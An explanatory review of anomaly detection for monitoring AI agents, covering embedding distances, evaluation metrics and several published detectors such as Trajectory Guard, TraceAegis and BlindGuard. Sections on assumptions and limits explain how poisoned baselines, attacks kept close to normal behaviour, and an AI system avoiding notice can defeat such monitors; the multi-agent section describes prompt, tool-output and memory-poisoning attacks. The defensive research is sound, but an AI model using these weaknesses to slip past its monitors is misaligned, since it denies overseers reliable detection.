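# Detecting anomalous AI activity by embedding distance from normal behaviour

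## How distance from normal behaviour is measured

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Banks use anomaly detection to find stolen cards, factories to find failing machines and network administrators to find intruders. Developers can apply it to AI systems too, because a chatbot or an agent (a language model that also acts, by running commands, calling software tools or sending messages) leaves a record of what it received and did. Software can turn each piece of that record into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar items have embeddings close together. A piece whose embedding lies far from those of normal activity becomes a candidate for inspection.

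The main alternative to anomaly detection is to look for known attacks. An antivirus scanner compares files with fingerprints of catalogued malware, and a simple prompt filter searches for phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions". This kind of matching finds only what somebody has already catalogued. Anomaly detection, which the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed for computer intrusions in 1986, needs no example of the attack. A supervised detector learns from labelled examples of both normal and bad activity. It can recognise variations on the attacks in its training data, but is less reliable on attacks unlike them. Ruff and colleagues point out that labelled anomalies rarely exist in quantity and rarely represent everything that could go wrong. They add that known bad examples can improve detection significantly where a developer has some, so developers train on normal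 data alone mainly because suitable anomalies are scarce.

### From a log to an alarm

A developer who builds such a detector first decides what to record and in what units. The unit might be one prompt, one tool call, one message between agents, or a whole trajectory (the sequence of steps an agent takes on one task). This choice affects which anomalies the detector can find. Ruff and colleagues distinguish point anomalies, which are single odd items, from group anomalies, which are sets of related items that are odd only when taken together. For example, an agent that reads four thousand customer files in an hour may be copying the database, but a detector that scores each read separately will miss this because reading one file is a normal part of the agent's job.

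The developer next represents each item as a vector, called an embedding. For text, the developer typically runs each item through an existing neural network, which returns a vector of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. A model's internal state is already a vector of activations, the numbers that a neural network computes while processing an input. In both cases the vector usually comes from a network trained for another purpose, such as search or text generation, and the detector cannot use any information that network discarded.

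The developer then collects a baseline of activity assumed to be normal and fits a model to it. The model can be as simple as an average of the baseline vectors, or it can store every vector. A detector fitted only to normal examples is called a one-class detector. What counts as normal often depends on context. For example, deleting hundreds of files is routine for a clean-up agent but alarming for an agent that answers email. Developers can handle this by using a separate baseline for each role, though each baseline then has less data.

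The detector gives each new item an anomaly score, which measures how far the item lies from the baseline, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold by scoring normal items that were not used to fit the baseline. With 1,000 such items, if the threshold is set at the fiftieth-highest score, about 5% of future normal items will exceed it. Baseline items are unsuitable for this because the model was fitted to them, so their scores tend to be too low. In methods that measure distance to the closest baseline item, for example, every baseline item is its own closest item and scores zero. Strict thresholds also need more data. With the same 1,000 items and a target of 1%, the threshold depends on only the ten highest scores, and the true rate of false alarms could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.

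No step so far has required an example of bad behaviour, so the threshold controls only the rate of false alarms. How many attacks the detector catches at that threshold is unknown until someone tests it on attacks. Ruff and colleagues base the choice of threshold on how much harm each kind of error does. When a miss is very harmful, as in fraud detection or medical diagnosis, it makes sense to accept more false alarms. When there is a lot of data, as in monitoring, a high rate of false alarms is hard to manage. Watching an AI system for sabotage involves both harmful misses and a lot of data, which is partly why the numbers below matter.

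### Three distances and two relatives

Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For vectors $x$ and $y$ it is

$$d_{\cos}(x,y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

Cosine distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. A simple detector scores each new item by its cosine distance from the baseline's mean.

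Such a detector treats a deviation in one direction like a deviation in any other. Normal activity, however, varies a great deal in some respects and hardly at all in others. An office assistant's messages might range over hundreds of topics while almost never containing a password. Mahalanobis distance takes account of this by scaling each deviation by how much the baseline varies in that direction. Given $n$ baseline vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the developer computes their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a square table of how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together:

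$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{\top}$$

The distance of a new item $x$ is then

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

The matrix inverse looks forbidding, but the formula has a plain equivalent. Turn the axes until they line up with the directions in which the baseline varies, and

$$d_M(x)^2 = \sum_j \frac{y_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

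where $y_j$ is the item's offset from the mean along direction $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the baseline's variance along it. In other words, express every offset in standard deviations, square, add up and take the root. Many papers leave out the root, which changes the numbers but not the ranking. If the baseline follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, ranking items by this distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are.

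An invented example in two dimensions shows how much the scaling can matter. The baseline has mean (0, 0), variance 4 along the first axis and variance 0.25 along the second, with no correlation between them. The standard deviations are therefore 2 and 0.5. Take two new items, one at (3, 0) and one at (0, 1.5). By ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance the first is twice as far out as the second, 3 against 1.5. By Mahalanobis distance the order flips:

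$$d_M(3,0) = \sqrt{\tfrac{9}{4}} = 1.5, \qquad d_M(0,1.5) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2.25}{0.25}} = 3$$

If the baseline is Gaussian, about a third of normal items have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (3, 0), and only about one in ninety have a larger one than (0, 1.5). A threshold that flags 5% of normal items is at a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.45, so it flags (0, 1.5) but not (3, 0). A Euclidean threshold with the same false-alarm rate would be just under 4 and would flag neither point. Cosine distance from the mean is undefined here because the mean is at the origin and so has no direction.

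Distance from a mean, however scaled, goes wrong when the baseline has more than one centre. An assistant that spends half its time writing code and half booking travel produces two clusters of vectors, and the mean falls in the empty gap between them. An item in that gap resembles nothing the assistant has ever done, yet it scores close to zero. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the trouble by measuring from the baseline's members instead:

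$$d_k(x) = \lVert x - x_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest baseline item to $x$. Some versions average the distances to the $k$ closest items, and others use cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance. A $k$ above 1 makes the score less sensitive to a single stray item in the baseline. The method assumes nothing about the baseline's shape, but it has to store and search the whole baseline, and it gives high scores to normal activity that is thinly spread in the embedding space.

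Two other methods are fairly common. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) introduced the local outlier factor, which compares how tightly packed the data is around an item with how tightly packed it is around that item's neighbours. The ratio is about 1 deep inside a cluster, whether the cluster is loose or dense, and higher for an item that is more isolated than its neighbours. The one-class support vector machine, from *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1999), draws a boundary around the baseline so that the probability of a normal item falling outside it is no higher than a limit chosen beforehand.

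### Counting catches and false alarms

Developers need bad examples, at least to test a detector. Suppose a developer tests one on 1,000 normal items and 50 bad ones, and it flags 50 of the normal items and 40 of the bad ones.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | share of normal items that the detector wrongly flags | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |
| Recall (true-positive rate) | share of bad items that it flags | 40 / 50 = 80% |
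| Precision | share of flagged items that really are bad | 40 / 90 = 44% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.57 |

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Precision and F1 depend on the share of attacks in the data as well as on the detector, so both fall when attacks are rarer than they were in the test set. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on that share, but both change with the threshold.

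The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures detection performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random bad item scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The AUROC is convenient for comparing methods, and most papers report it, but it averages over thresholds nobody would use, including those that flag half of all normal traffic.

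Work on image recognition often swaps the labels and treats normal images as the positives. In that literature, the "false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate" is the share of anomalous images that the detector misses when it flags 5% of normal ones. The results below all use the table's definitions.

### Fitting the distance in many dimensions

Much of current practice goes back to *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018). They took the internal vectors of trained image classifiers and computed one mean per image category and a single covariance matrix for all categories. They scored each image by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest category mean. In one test, the classifier was trained on a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, and the anomalies were pictures from an unrelated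 collection. Their full method caught 90.9% of the anomalies at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 45.6% for ODIN, the best earlier method, which relies on the classifier's confidence in its answer.

The distance accounts for only part of that result. In Lee and colleagues' breakdown for a different pair of image sets, the distance on its own caught 54.5% of the anomalies and ODIN caught 86.6%. The Mahalanobis method beat ODIN only with at least one of two additions. Adding a small calculated disturbance to each image brought it to 92.3%, combining the scores from several layers of the network brought it to 91.5%, and doing both brought it to 96.4%. The breakdown also shows that methods with similar AUROCs can have very different detection rates. The plain distance had an AUROC of 0.939 and ODIN one of 0.967, but at the 5% setting ODIN caught 32 percentage points more of the anomalies.

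Activity logs seldom come with clear categories, so detectors for AI systems mostly use a single mean. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tested this simplification in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* On the same images as in the breakdown above, one overall mean and covariance gave an AUROC of 0.939, the same as using a mean per category. On kinds of anomaly they had not tuned for, the single mean's AUROC was up to 0.05 lower than the per-category version's with one set of normal images and up to 0.03 higher with another.

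They also compared how well different directions in the embedding detect anomalies. Their vectors had 512 dimensions, and the nine directions of greatest variation accounted for about 70% of the total variance. Those nine were enough for the network's actual task of naming the picture, with 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. For detecting anomalies, however, they gave an AUROC of only 0.881, slightly worse than plain Euclidean distance at 0.893. The other 503 directions, in which normal images barely differ from one another, gave 0.941 by themselves. This suggests that anomalies tend to stand out in directions where normal items vary little, as on the second axis of the invented example.

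The directions with little variance are also the hardest to estimate. If a developer has 200 normal trajectories, each embedded in 1,024 dimensions, then after the mean is subtracted they can spread over at most 199 directions. The baseline shows no variance in the remaining 825, so the formula divides by zero and $\Sigma^{-1}$ does not exist. *Covariance matrix estimation in the singular case using regularized Cholesky factor* (2025) describes the estimate as unreliable even when the samples slightly outnumber the dimensions. The errors are also systematic, with the largest variances coming out too large and the smallest too small. If the true variance along some direction is 0.25 and the estimate is 0.01, an ordinary offset of 0.5 counts as five standard deviations when it is really one.

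The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls all the variances towards their average. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, mix the measured covariance with the identity matrix $I$, the matrix for data that varies equally in every direction:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\rho)\,\Sigma + \rho\, m I$$

where $m$ is the average variance and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the pull. They derive a formula that picks $\rho$ from the data. Suppose that in the invented example a small sample had happened to show variances of 4 and 0. The average is 2, and with $\rho = 0.1$ the shrunk variances are 3.8 and 0.2. The point (0, 1.5), which had an infinite distance a moment ago, now has one of about 3.4, not far from the correct 3.

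Stronger shrinkage makes the distance treat all directions more alike, until at $\rho = 1$ the ranking is the same as the Euclidean one. The findings of Kamoi and Kobayashi suggest that this removes the advantage of Mahalanobis distance, which comes from the contrast between directions in which normal behaviour varies little and those in which it varies a lot. A Mahalanobis detector fitted to a few hundred trajectories may therefore offer little benefit over Euclidean distance, and the only real fix is to collect more data on normal behaviour.

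Differences in vector length can also distort Mahalanobis distance. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines why the distance works well on some image classifiers and badly on others of similar quality. If vectors with around a thousand dimensions followed a Gaussian distribution, their lengths would cluster closely around one value. In the classifiers where the method did badly, lengths varied far more, both between categories and within them. The distance then depended largely on length, so images with short vectors received low anomaly scores whatever they showed. The method often missed plain black or single-colour images, which should be the easiest anomalies to detect, because they produce weak activations and therefore short vectors.

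The fix is to divide each vector by its own length, $\hat{x} = x / \lVert x \rVert$, before computing the mean, the covariance and the distance. Across 44 image classifiers and five collections of odd images, this cut the average share of anomalies missed at a 5% false-positive rate from 42.5% to 34.9%. Two classifiers that had failed 10 and 14 of 17 simple tests using blank pictures and similar synthetic images failed none after the change. Three of the 44 classifiers did slightly worse, and in two of those the vector lengths were already well behaved.

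Nearest-neighbour distance missed 48.9% of anomalies on average in the same comparison, more than either version of Mahalanobis distance. That ranking may not hold for agents and prompts, because Müller and Hein tested only images, and image classifiers come with large training sets from which to estimate a covariance. Even their best method, with over a million normal examples to learn from, missed more than a third of the anomalies on average, though nobody had designed those anomalies to evade it.

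### What the method takes for granted

Every detector of this kind assumes that the baseline is clean and representative, that the embedding keeps the differences that matter, that normal activity does not change over time, and that harmful activity is unusual.

A baseline for an AI system usually comes from logs that nobody has fully checked. Ruff and colleagues describe such data as a mixture of normal items and a fraction $\eta$ of undetected anomalies, and note that the fitted boundary becomes more distorted as $\eta$ grows. If attacks at (0, 5) make up just 2% of the invented baseline, the variance along the second axis rises from 0.25 to about 0.74, the mean shifts a little, and the distance of the point (0, 1.5) drops from 3 to about 1.6. More than a tenth of normal items now score higher than that, so no threshold with a 5% false-positive rate will catch the point. With nearest-neighbour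 distance and $k = 1$, a single bad item in the baseline gives every close copy of it a score near zero. Gaps in the baseline cause false positives. For example, logs collected in June contain no year-end accounting, so the detector will flag that work in December.

The distance reflects only the information in the embedding vectors. Ruff and colleagues point out that, in a pixel-by-pixel comparison, a dog can be closer to a cat with a similar coat than some cat breeds are to each other. Similarly, a general-purpose embedding model produces nearly the same vector for two payment instructions that differ in a single digit of the account number, even though one of them may be theft. Features that vary widely but have no bearing on safety can also dominate the distance and mask the relevant ones.

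Normal activity also changes. Customers bring new requests, developers add tools, and an updated model phrases its plans differently. Ruff and colleagues sort unusual items into three kinds, using cats as the normal class: a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed of cat is an outlier, and a newly bred one is a novelty, a sign that what counts as normal has changed. They drop the distinction because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same. A distance-based detector places both the dog and the new breed far from normal, so someone still has to work out which is which and decide whether to refit the baseline.

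The remaining assumption is that harm is unusual, and how reasonable this is depends heavily on the setting. Some well-known methods, such as the one-class support vector machine, implicitly treat anomalies as equally likely to appear anywhere in the space. This is a reasonable guess for a failing machine, because its faults don't depend on where the baseline lies. But an attacker has reason to stay close to the baseline, and an AI system trying to avoid notice might too. Researchers have long known that deliberate evasion can work against detectors of this type. Kamoi and Kobayashi cite earlier experiments in which attackers got past several of them fairly easily.

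Even without an adversary, distance measures how unusual an item is, not how harmful it is. A user who writes in Welsh, or an agent given a new kind of task, will be far from the baseline but do no damage. An agent that emails a customer list to the wrong company may produce a message much like the hundreds of legitimate ones it sent that week. Better statistics can reduce errors caused by a poor estimate of the baseline, but they cannot help when the harmful act falls within it. If bad activity has exactly the same distribution as normal activity, no detector that sees only that activity can do better than guessing.

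## Agent plans reduced to a single averaged vector

An agent that changes a phone contract or books a trip works through a list of steps, and the number of steps varies by task. Most outlier detectors need one fixed-length vector per item, so the simplest solution is to embed each step and average the embeddings. Advani (2026) started with this approach in *Trajectory Guard*, reported that it failed, and then built a more elaborate detector.

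The good plans came from two public collections. Galileo's plans are lists of plain-language commands for businesses such as banks and phone companies, while AgentAlign's are sequences of structured tool calls. Advani used 5,752 good plans for training, 1,015 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Advani made the bad plans by having OpenAI's GPT-5 insert one, two or three wrong steps into other good plans. In one example, GPT-5 started with a plan to check roaming charges, add international calling, upgrade a phone and move a landline, and added irrelevant steps to search for new applications and check for tower maintenance. The test set included 836 of these bad plans.

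Advani ran three standard detectors on the averaged vectors. The best, a variational autoencoder, caught 57% of the bad plans, with an F1 of 0.69. It is a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal vectors, and a vector it rebuilds badly counts as anomalous. The one-class support vector machine had an F1 of 0.55, and the isolation forest, which flags items that take few random cuts to separate from the rest of the data, had 0.53. Those two were no better than guessing. A detector that flagged every plan would have had an F1 of 0.63, because 45.5% of the test plans were bad. The published precision and recall imply that the support vector machine flagged about 73% of the good plans and 71% of the bad ones.

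### How one bad step disappears

For a plan whose steps have the vectors $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the averaged vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

If one step in an $n$-step plan is offset by $\delta$ from where a normal step would be, the average vector $v$ moves by only $\delta/n$, which is a tenth of the offset in a ten-step plan.

Whether a detector can notice such a small shift depends on how much the averages of normal plans vary. Take an invented example along a single direction of the embedding. Normal plans have different centres because their tasks differ, and these centres have a standard deviation of 1. The steps of each plan scatter around its centre, also with a standard deviation of 1. Single steps then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.41$, and averages of ten steps have one of $\sqrt{1+1/10} \approx 1.05$. Now suppose that nine steps of a plan lie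 exactly at the baseline's mean and the tenth lies 5 units away. In standard deviations, the distances of the bad step and of the whole plan's average are

$$\frac{5}{1.41} \approx 3.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.5}{1.05} \approx 0.48$$

Only about one normal step in 2,500 is as far from normal as the bad step. After averaging, 63% of normal plans are further from normal than the plan that contains it. Averaging smooths out the variation between steps, but the differences between tasks remain, and they are much larger than the effect of one bad step on the average. Averaging a risk score over the turns of a conversation weakens it for the same reason.

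Averaging is better at detecting a run in which every step is slightly off in the same direction than one with a single harmful action. If all ten steps were 2 units away in the same direction, each would be only 1.4 standard deviations out, but their average would be 1.9 out. Averaging also ignores the order of steps, so a plan that checks a payment and then sends it has the same average as one that sends the payment and then checks it.

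A developer can avoid the dilution by scoring each step separately. But a ten-step plan then has ten chances to raise a false alarm, so keeping false alarms to 5% of plans means flagging only about 0.5% of steps. In the invented example, that puts the threshold at about 2.8 standard deviations, and the detector still flags the bad step.

On real agents, however, scoring steps separately helps less than this suggests. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted detectors to about 100 successful runs of a tool-using agent, then looked for the steps that had caused other runs to fail. When they scored each step separately, a one-class support vector machine had an AUROC of 0.57 and an isolation forest 0.59, not far above guessing. Dilution is only part of the problem, because many wrong steps are ordinary steps in the wrong place. Checking for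 tower maintenance, for example, is normal for a phone company's agent. In the phone-contract example, the inserted steps make up a third of the plan, so the average would move by a third of their offset, which is very little if the offset is already small.

Yeh and colleagues built OAT, a detector that takes context into account by learning how the vectors of successful runs change from step to step. It scores each new step by its distance from the expected path. Its AUROC was 0.63, better but still weak. Its F1 was 0.42 to 0.44, depending on how it selected steps, compared with 0.41 for the two simple detectors and 0.18 for GPT-5 when prompted to name the faulty steps. Its main advantage over GPT-5 is speed. OAT took about a second per run, nearly all of it spent extracting activations, while GPT-5 took about 40 seconds.

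Labelled examples make a bigger difference. *TripletAD* (Wadhwa and Nath, 2026) trained a supervised detector on the vectors of single steps, some of which contained an injected error. On new failed runs, the highest-scoring step was the injected one 68.8% of the time, against 35.6% for a random choice. On household tasks that averaged 30 steps, the figures were 79.6% and 3.3%. Step vectors can therefore hold enough information to locate an error, even where distance from normal does not reveal it. But this task was easier than monitoring, because every run was known to contain exactly one error and the detector scored each run only after it had finished.

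### Adding the task and the order of steps

Advani's first fix was to compare each plan with the task it was meant to carry out. This involved fine-tuning a small text-embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, on pairs of tasks and plans so that each plan's vector would lie close to its task's. A plan far from its task then counts as anomalous, even if it would be normal for a different task. This raised the F1 score to about 0.82, but the model still ignored the order of the steps, and training on one plan format made it worse on the other.

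The second repair, Trajectory Guard itself, also learns order. One part of the network turns the task into a vector $v_t$ of 128 numbers. Another part, a gated recurrent unit, reads the plan's steps in order and updates a summary after each one, ending with a vector $v_s$ that also has 128 numbers. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original sequence of steps from $v_s$. The training loss, which the network learns to make small, has two parts:

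$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \max\bigl(0,\; d(v_t, v_s) - d(v_t, v_{s'}) + 1\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is a distance and $v_{s'}$ is the vector of a plan for some other task. If a task lies 0.4 from its own plan and 0.9 from the other plan, the contrastive loss is 0.5. The loss is zero when the other plan is at least 1 unit further from the task than its own plan. The reconstruction loss is the mean squared difference between the original step vectors and the rebuilt ones. It is low for sequences that resemble those in the training data and should be high for a plan whose steps do not follow from one another.

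Neither part needs bad plans in training, because the other good plans in each batch serve as the mismatches. Advani did use bad plans to set the threshold, choosing the value with the highest F1 on a validation set that included GPT-5's corruptions. F1 on that set was 0.92 with both losses, 0.82 with the contrastive loss alone, and 0.75 with the reconstruction loss alone. Comparing a plan with its task therefore detects more on its own than modelling the plan's sequence does, but each catches bad plans that the other misses.

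The F1 on the test set was also 0.92. Advani compared the detector with four LLM judges, language models that read the task and plan and answer "good" or "anomaly". The table also covers two outside collections that contain only bad runs, RAS-Eval (3,802 attacks) and Who&When (184 failures). The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | F1 on GPT-5's corruptions | False-positive rate | Recall on RAS-Eval | Recall on Who&When | Time per plan |
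|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 5% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.95 | 6% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 10% | 0.96 | 0.79 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 0.85 | 23% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.81 | 17% | 0.76 | 0.88 | 892 ms |

Trajectory Guard is about as accurate as the better judges and, on a graphics processor, at least 17 times faster. On an ordinary processor it takes 161 ms, which is still more than three times faster than the quickest judge. By late 2026, all four judges were well behind the best models available.

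Accuracy declines as plans get longer, with F1 falling from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of eleven or more. Advani attributes this to the 128-number summary, which cannot hold all the details of a long plan, so the decoder rebuilds even valid long plans badly and the detector raises more false alarms. Like the average, the summary has a fixed size however long the plan is, which is a serious limitation for agents whose runs contain hundreds of steps.

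### How much the test results prove

GPT-5 wrote all the bad plans in the main test, with instructions to insert steps that were plausible but logically inconsistent with the rest of the plan. Real failures and attacks may look different. The inserted steps also make the plans longer, and longer plans are harder to rebuild, so the detector may partly be detecting length. Advani acknowledges a risk of circularity and relies on the two outside collections to reduce it.

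Those collections are weaker evidence than their size suggests. For *RAS-Eval*, Fu, Yuan and Wang (2025) wrote 58 attack templates for 29 tools and combined them across 80 tasks to produce the 3,802 attacks. Many of the attacks are therefore very similar, and a detector that recognises one template will score well on all its variants.

Who&When contains real failures, but they are ordinary mistakes, not attacks. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours working out which step had gone wrong in each run. The best language-model method that Zhang and colleagues tried found the right step only 14.2% of the time. It would be surprising if a small recurrent network had recognised such subtle mistakes in 92% of the logs. The network may have reacted to something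 simpler, such as the unfamiliar format of logs from systems that were not in its training data.

Neither outside set includes successful runs from the same systems, which would settle the matter. A detector that flagged everything would have a recall of 1.00 on both. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) lists this gap in its comparison of detectors, along with the unrealistically high share of bad plans in the main test. If one plan in 1,000 were bad, even the 5% false-positive rate measured on familiar plans would mean about fifty false alarms for each bad plan Trajectory Guard caught. Advani did not test plans written to evade the detector. Of the detectors in that comparison, only Praetor has been tested against attackers who adapt to it.

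### Checking tool calls against a learned order

TraceAegis (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) also learns from normal runs, but it keeps the steps separate and does not measure distance between embeddings. It reads the log of an agent's tool calls, including inputs and outputs. From the normal logs, it works out which tools come before which and which can swap places, then divides each run into short chains. For example, a hospital's triage agent might look up valid symptom keywords, ask for a recommended department, and then fetch the checklists for orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. TraceAegis treats this as two chains, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry.

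Next, a language model summarises the normal examples of each chain as a rule, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics". A new run fails if any of its chains has not occurred before. Otherwise, a language model checks whether its details satisfy the rule for each chain.

The researchers tested TraceAegis on a triage agent and a purchasing agent, with 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of these runs had unfamiliar sequences of calls, and the rest had familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as referring a patient with back pain to psychiatry. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis had an F1 of 0.965 for triage and 0.932 for purchasing, compared with 0.850 and 0.842 when the same model judged the runs without the learned chains and rules. The published scores imply false-positive rates of about 3% and 7%.

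TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences in the purchasing test, whichever language model it used. It was worse at catching familiar sequences with the wrong content, missing 20 of 150 with DeepSeek-V3 and 86 of 150 with the much smaller Gemma 3 27B. When an attack follows the usual order of calls, detection therefore depends on how well the language model interprets the content.

In a further test, a technology company's security staff attacked an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 manipulated sequences. In some of them, the attack made the agent write its report before running its final checks, reversing the normal order. An averaged vector could not reveal this swap, because the steps are the same in either order. The researchers do not give a false-positive rate for this test.

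All three agents followed fairly fixed workflows, averaging about five tool calls in normal triage runs and nine in purchasing runs. An agent that writes software or does open-ended research often produces new sequences, and TraceAegis would flag many of them. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) also points out that TraceAegis needs separate templates for each scenario.

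### Training on corrupted runs

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained on both normal and bad runs rather than normal runs alone. They started with 34,436 successful runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks. In each run they corrupted one step, usually near the middle, and had a language model write the rest as if the error had happened. There were three kinds of corruption: errors that make the task fail, loops and detours that waste effort, and continuing when the task is impossible or already finished. This produced 31,742 usable bad runs, which they paired with the originals. Human reviewers checked 500 examples and agreed with the recorded position of the error in 94.5% of them.

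The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to read a whole run, classify it as normal or anomalous, and identify the first wrong step. On runs held out from training, its F1, averaged over the two classes, was 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the same model without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model identified the exact step in 53.8% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the original. When the wrong step is identified, an agent can return to it instead of starting again.

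To test the method on a new kind of task, the researchers trained another version without the simulated physical tasks and then tested it on them. Its F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.84 for the version trained on those tasks, but it located only 38.3% of the errors, compared with 52.5%. This is good evidence that the model can recognise familiar kinds of error in unfamiliar work. It is not evidence that the model can recognise new kinds of error, because the same procedure had corrupted the runs in every domain. All three kinds of error are also failures of competence, so an agent that efficiently carried out a harmful task and stopped when it had finished would not fit any of them.

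## Steps and messages in teams of agents

Some developers have several agents work together on one problem. In a common arrangement, every agent answers the same question, reads the answers of the agents it is connected to, and then answers again. After a few rounds, the team takes a majority vote. An attacker who controls a few of the agents can mislead the rest, because they may adopt a wrong answer if it comes with a persuasive argument.

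A detector for such a team doesn't need a stored record of normal behaviour, because it can compare each agent with its teammates, whereas Trajectory Guard compares a plan with its task. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores each agent by its average similarity to the team and cuts off those with the lowest scores. The baseline is therefore the team's current behaviour, and an unfamiliar topic causes no false alarms because all the agents move to it together. The method requires most of the agents to be honest and the honest agents to resemble one another.

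### From replies to scores

BlindGuard turns each agent's reply into a vector $x_i$ with Sentence-BERT, an existing text-embedding model that stays unchanged throughout. It then joins three vectors end to end: the agent's own vector, a weighted sum $n_i$ of the vectors of the agents connected to it, and the mean $m$ of the whole team. A small neural network $g$ converts the result into a new vector:

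$$z_i = g(x_i \,\Vert\, n_i \,\Vert\, m)$$

The team mean is the same for every agent, so the network can't tell agents apart from it alone. It is included as a reference point for each agent's reply.

The network needs bad examples to learn from, and the training data contains only normal runs. Miao and colleagues therefore make artificial ones by adding noise to the vectors of randomly chosen agents:

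$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \alpha \,\lVert x_i \rVert\, u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is a random direction of length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the corruption. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given vector, so the cosine similarity between a reply and its corrupted copy is about $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. At the paper's standard setting of $\alpha = 0.8$, the similarity is 0.78. At $\alpha = 0.03$ the copy is nearly identical to the original, and at $\alpha = 10$ it is almost unrelated. On one set of attacks, the detector's AUROC was 0.52 with weak corruption, 0.75 with standard corruption and 0.63 with extreme corruption.

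Training uses a contrastive loss, which is low when agents with the same label have similar vectors and agents with different labels do not. For two agents $i$ and $j$ with the same label (normal or corrupted), it is

$$\ell_{ij} = \log\Bigl(1+\sum_{k} e^{(s_{ik}-s_{ij})/\tau}\Bigr)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between $z_i$ and $z_j$, the sum runs over the agents $k$ with the other label, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The total loss averages this over each agent's partners and then over all $N$ agents in the team. Suppose that $\tau$ is 0.5 and a normal agent has a similarity of 0.9 to another normal agent and 0.5 to a corrupted one. That pair contributes a loss of 0.37. If training pushes the similarity to the corrupted agent down to 0, the loss falls to 0.15.

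Once trained, the detector gives each agent the anomaly score

$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(z_i, z_j)$$

A high score means that the agent's vector is unlike the other agents' vectors. BlindGuard cuts the connections of the highest-scoring agents before the next round of messages.

The weakness of this training is that real attacks produce fluent text about the question at hand rather than moving a reply in a random direction. Miao and colleagues accept that a carefully written attack could stay close enough to normal replies to escape detection.

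### Catching three attackers at a time

The tests covered three ways of attacking an agent: planting false instructions in its prompt, feeding it misleading tool outputs, and putting false information in its memory. Three agents were compromised in every test. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the setup, reports a team size of eight. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and the researchers connected them in a chain, a tree, a star or a random pattern. The main comparison is with G-Safeguard, a supervised detector trained on the same kinds of attack. The figures below are averages over the four patterns, and an attack's success rate is measured after three rounds.

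| Attack | AUROC, BlindGuard | AUROC, G-Safeguard | Success, no defence | Success, BlindGuard | Success, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, common-sense questions | 0.79 | 1.00 | 42% | 25% | 19% |
| Prompt, exam questions | 0.85 | 0.99 | 38% | 22% | 18% |
| Prompt, school mathematics | 0.69 | 0.99 | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Tool outputs | 0.86 | 1.00 | 44% | 15% | 7% |
| Memory, poisoned records | 0.83 | 1.00 | 23% | 8% | 4% |
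| Memory, common-sense questions | 0.75 | 0.95 | 25% | 8% | 5% |
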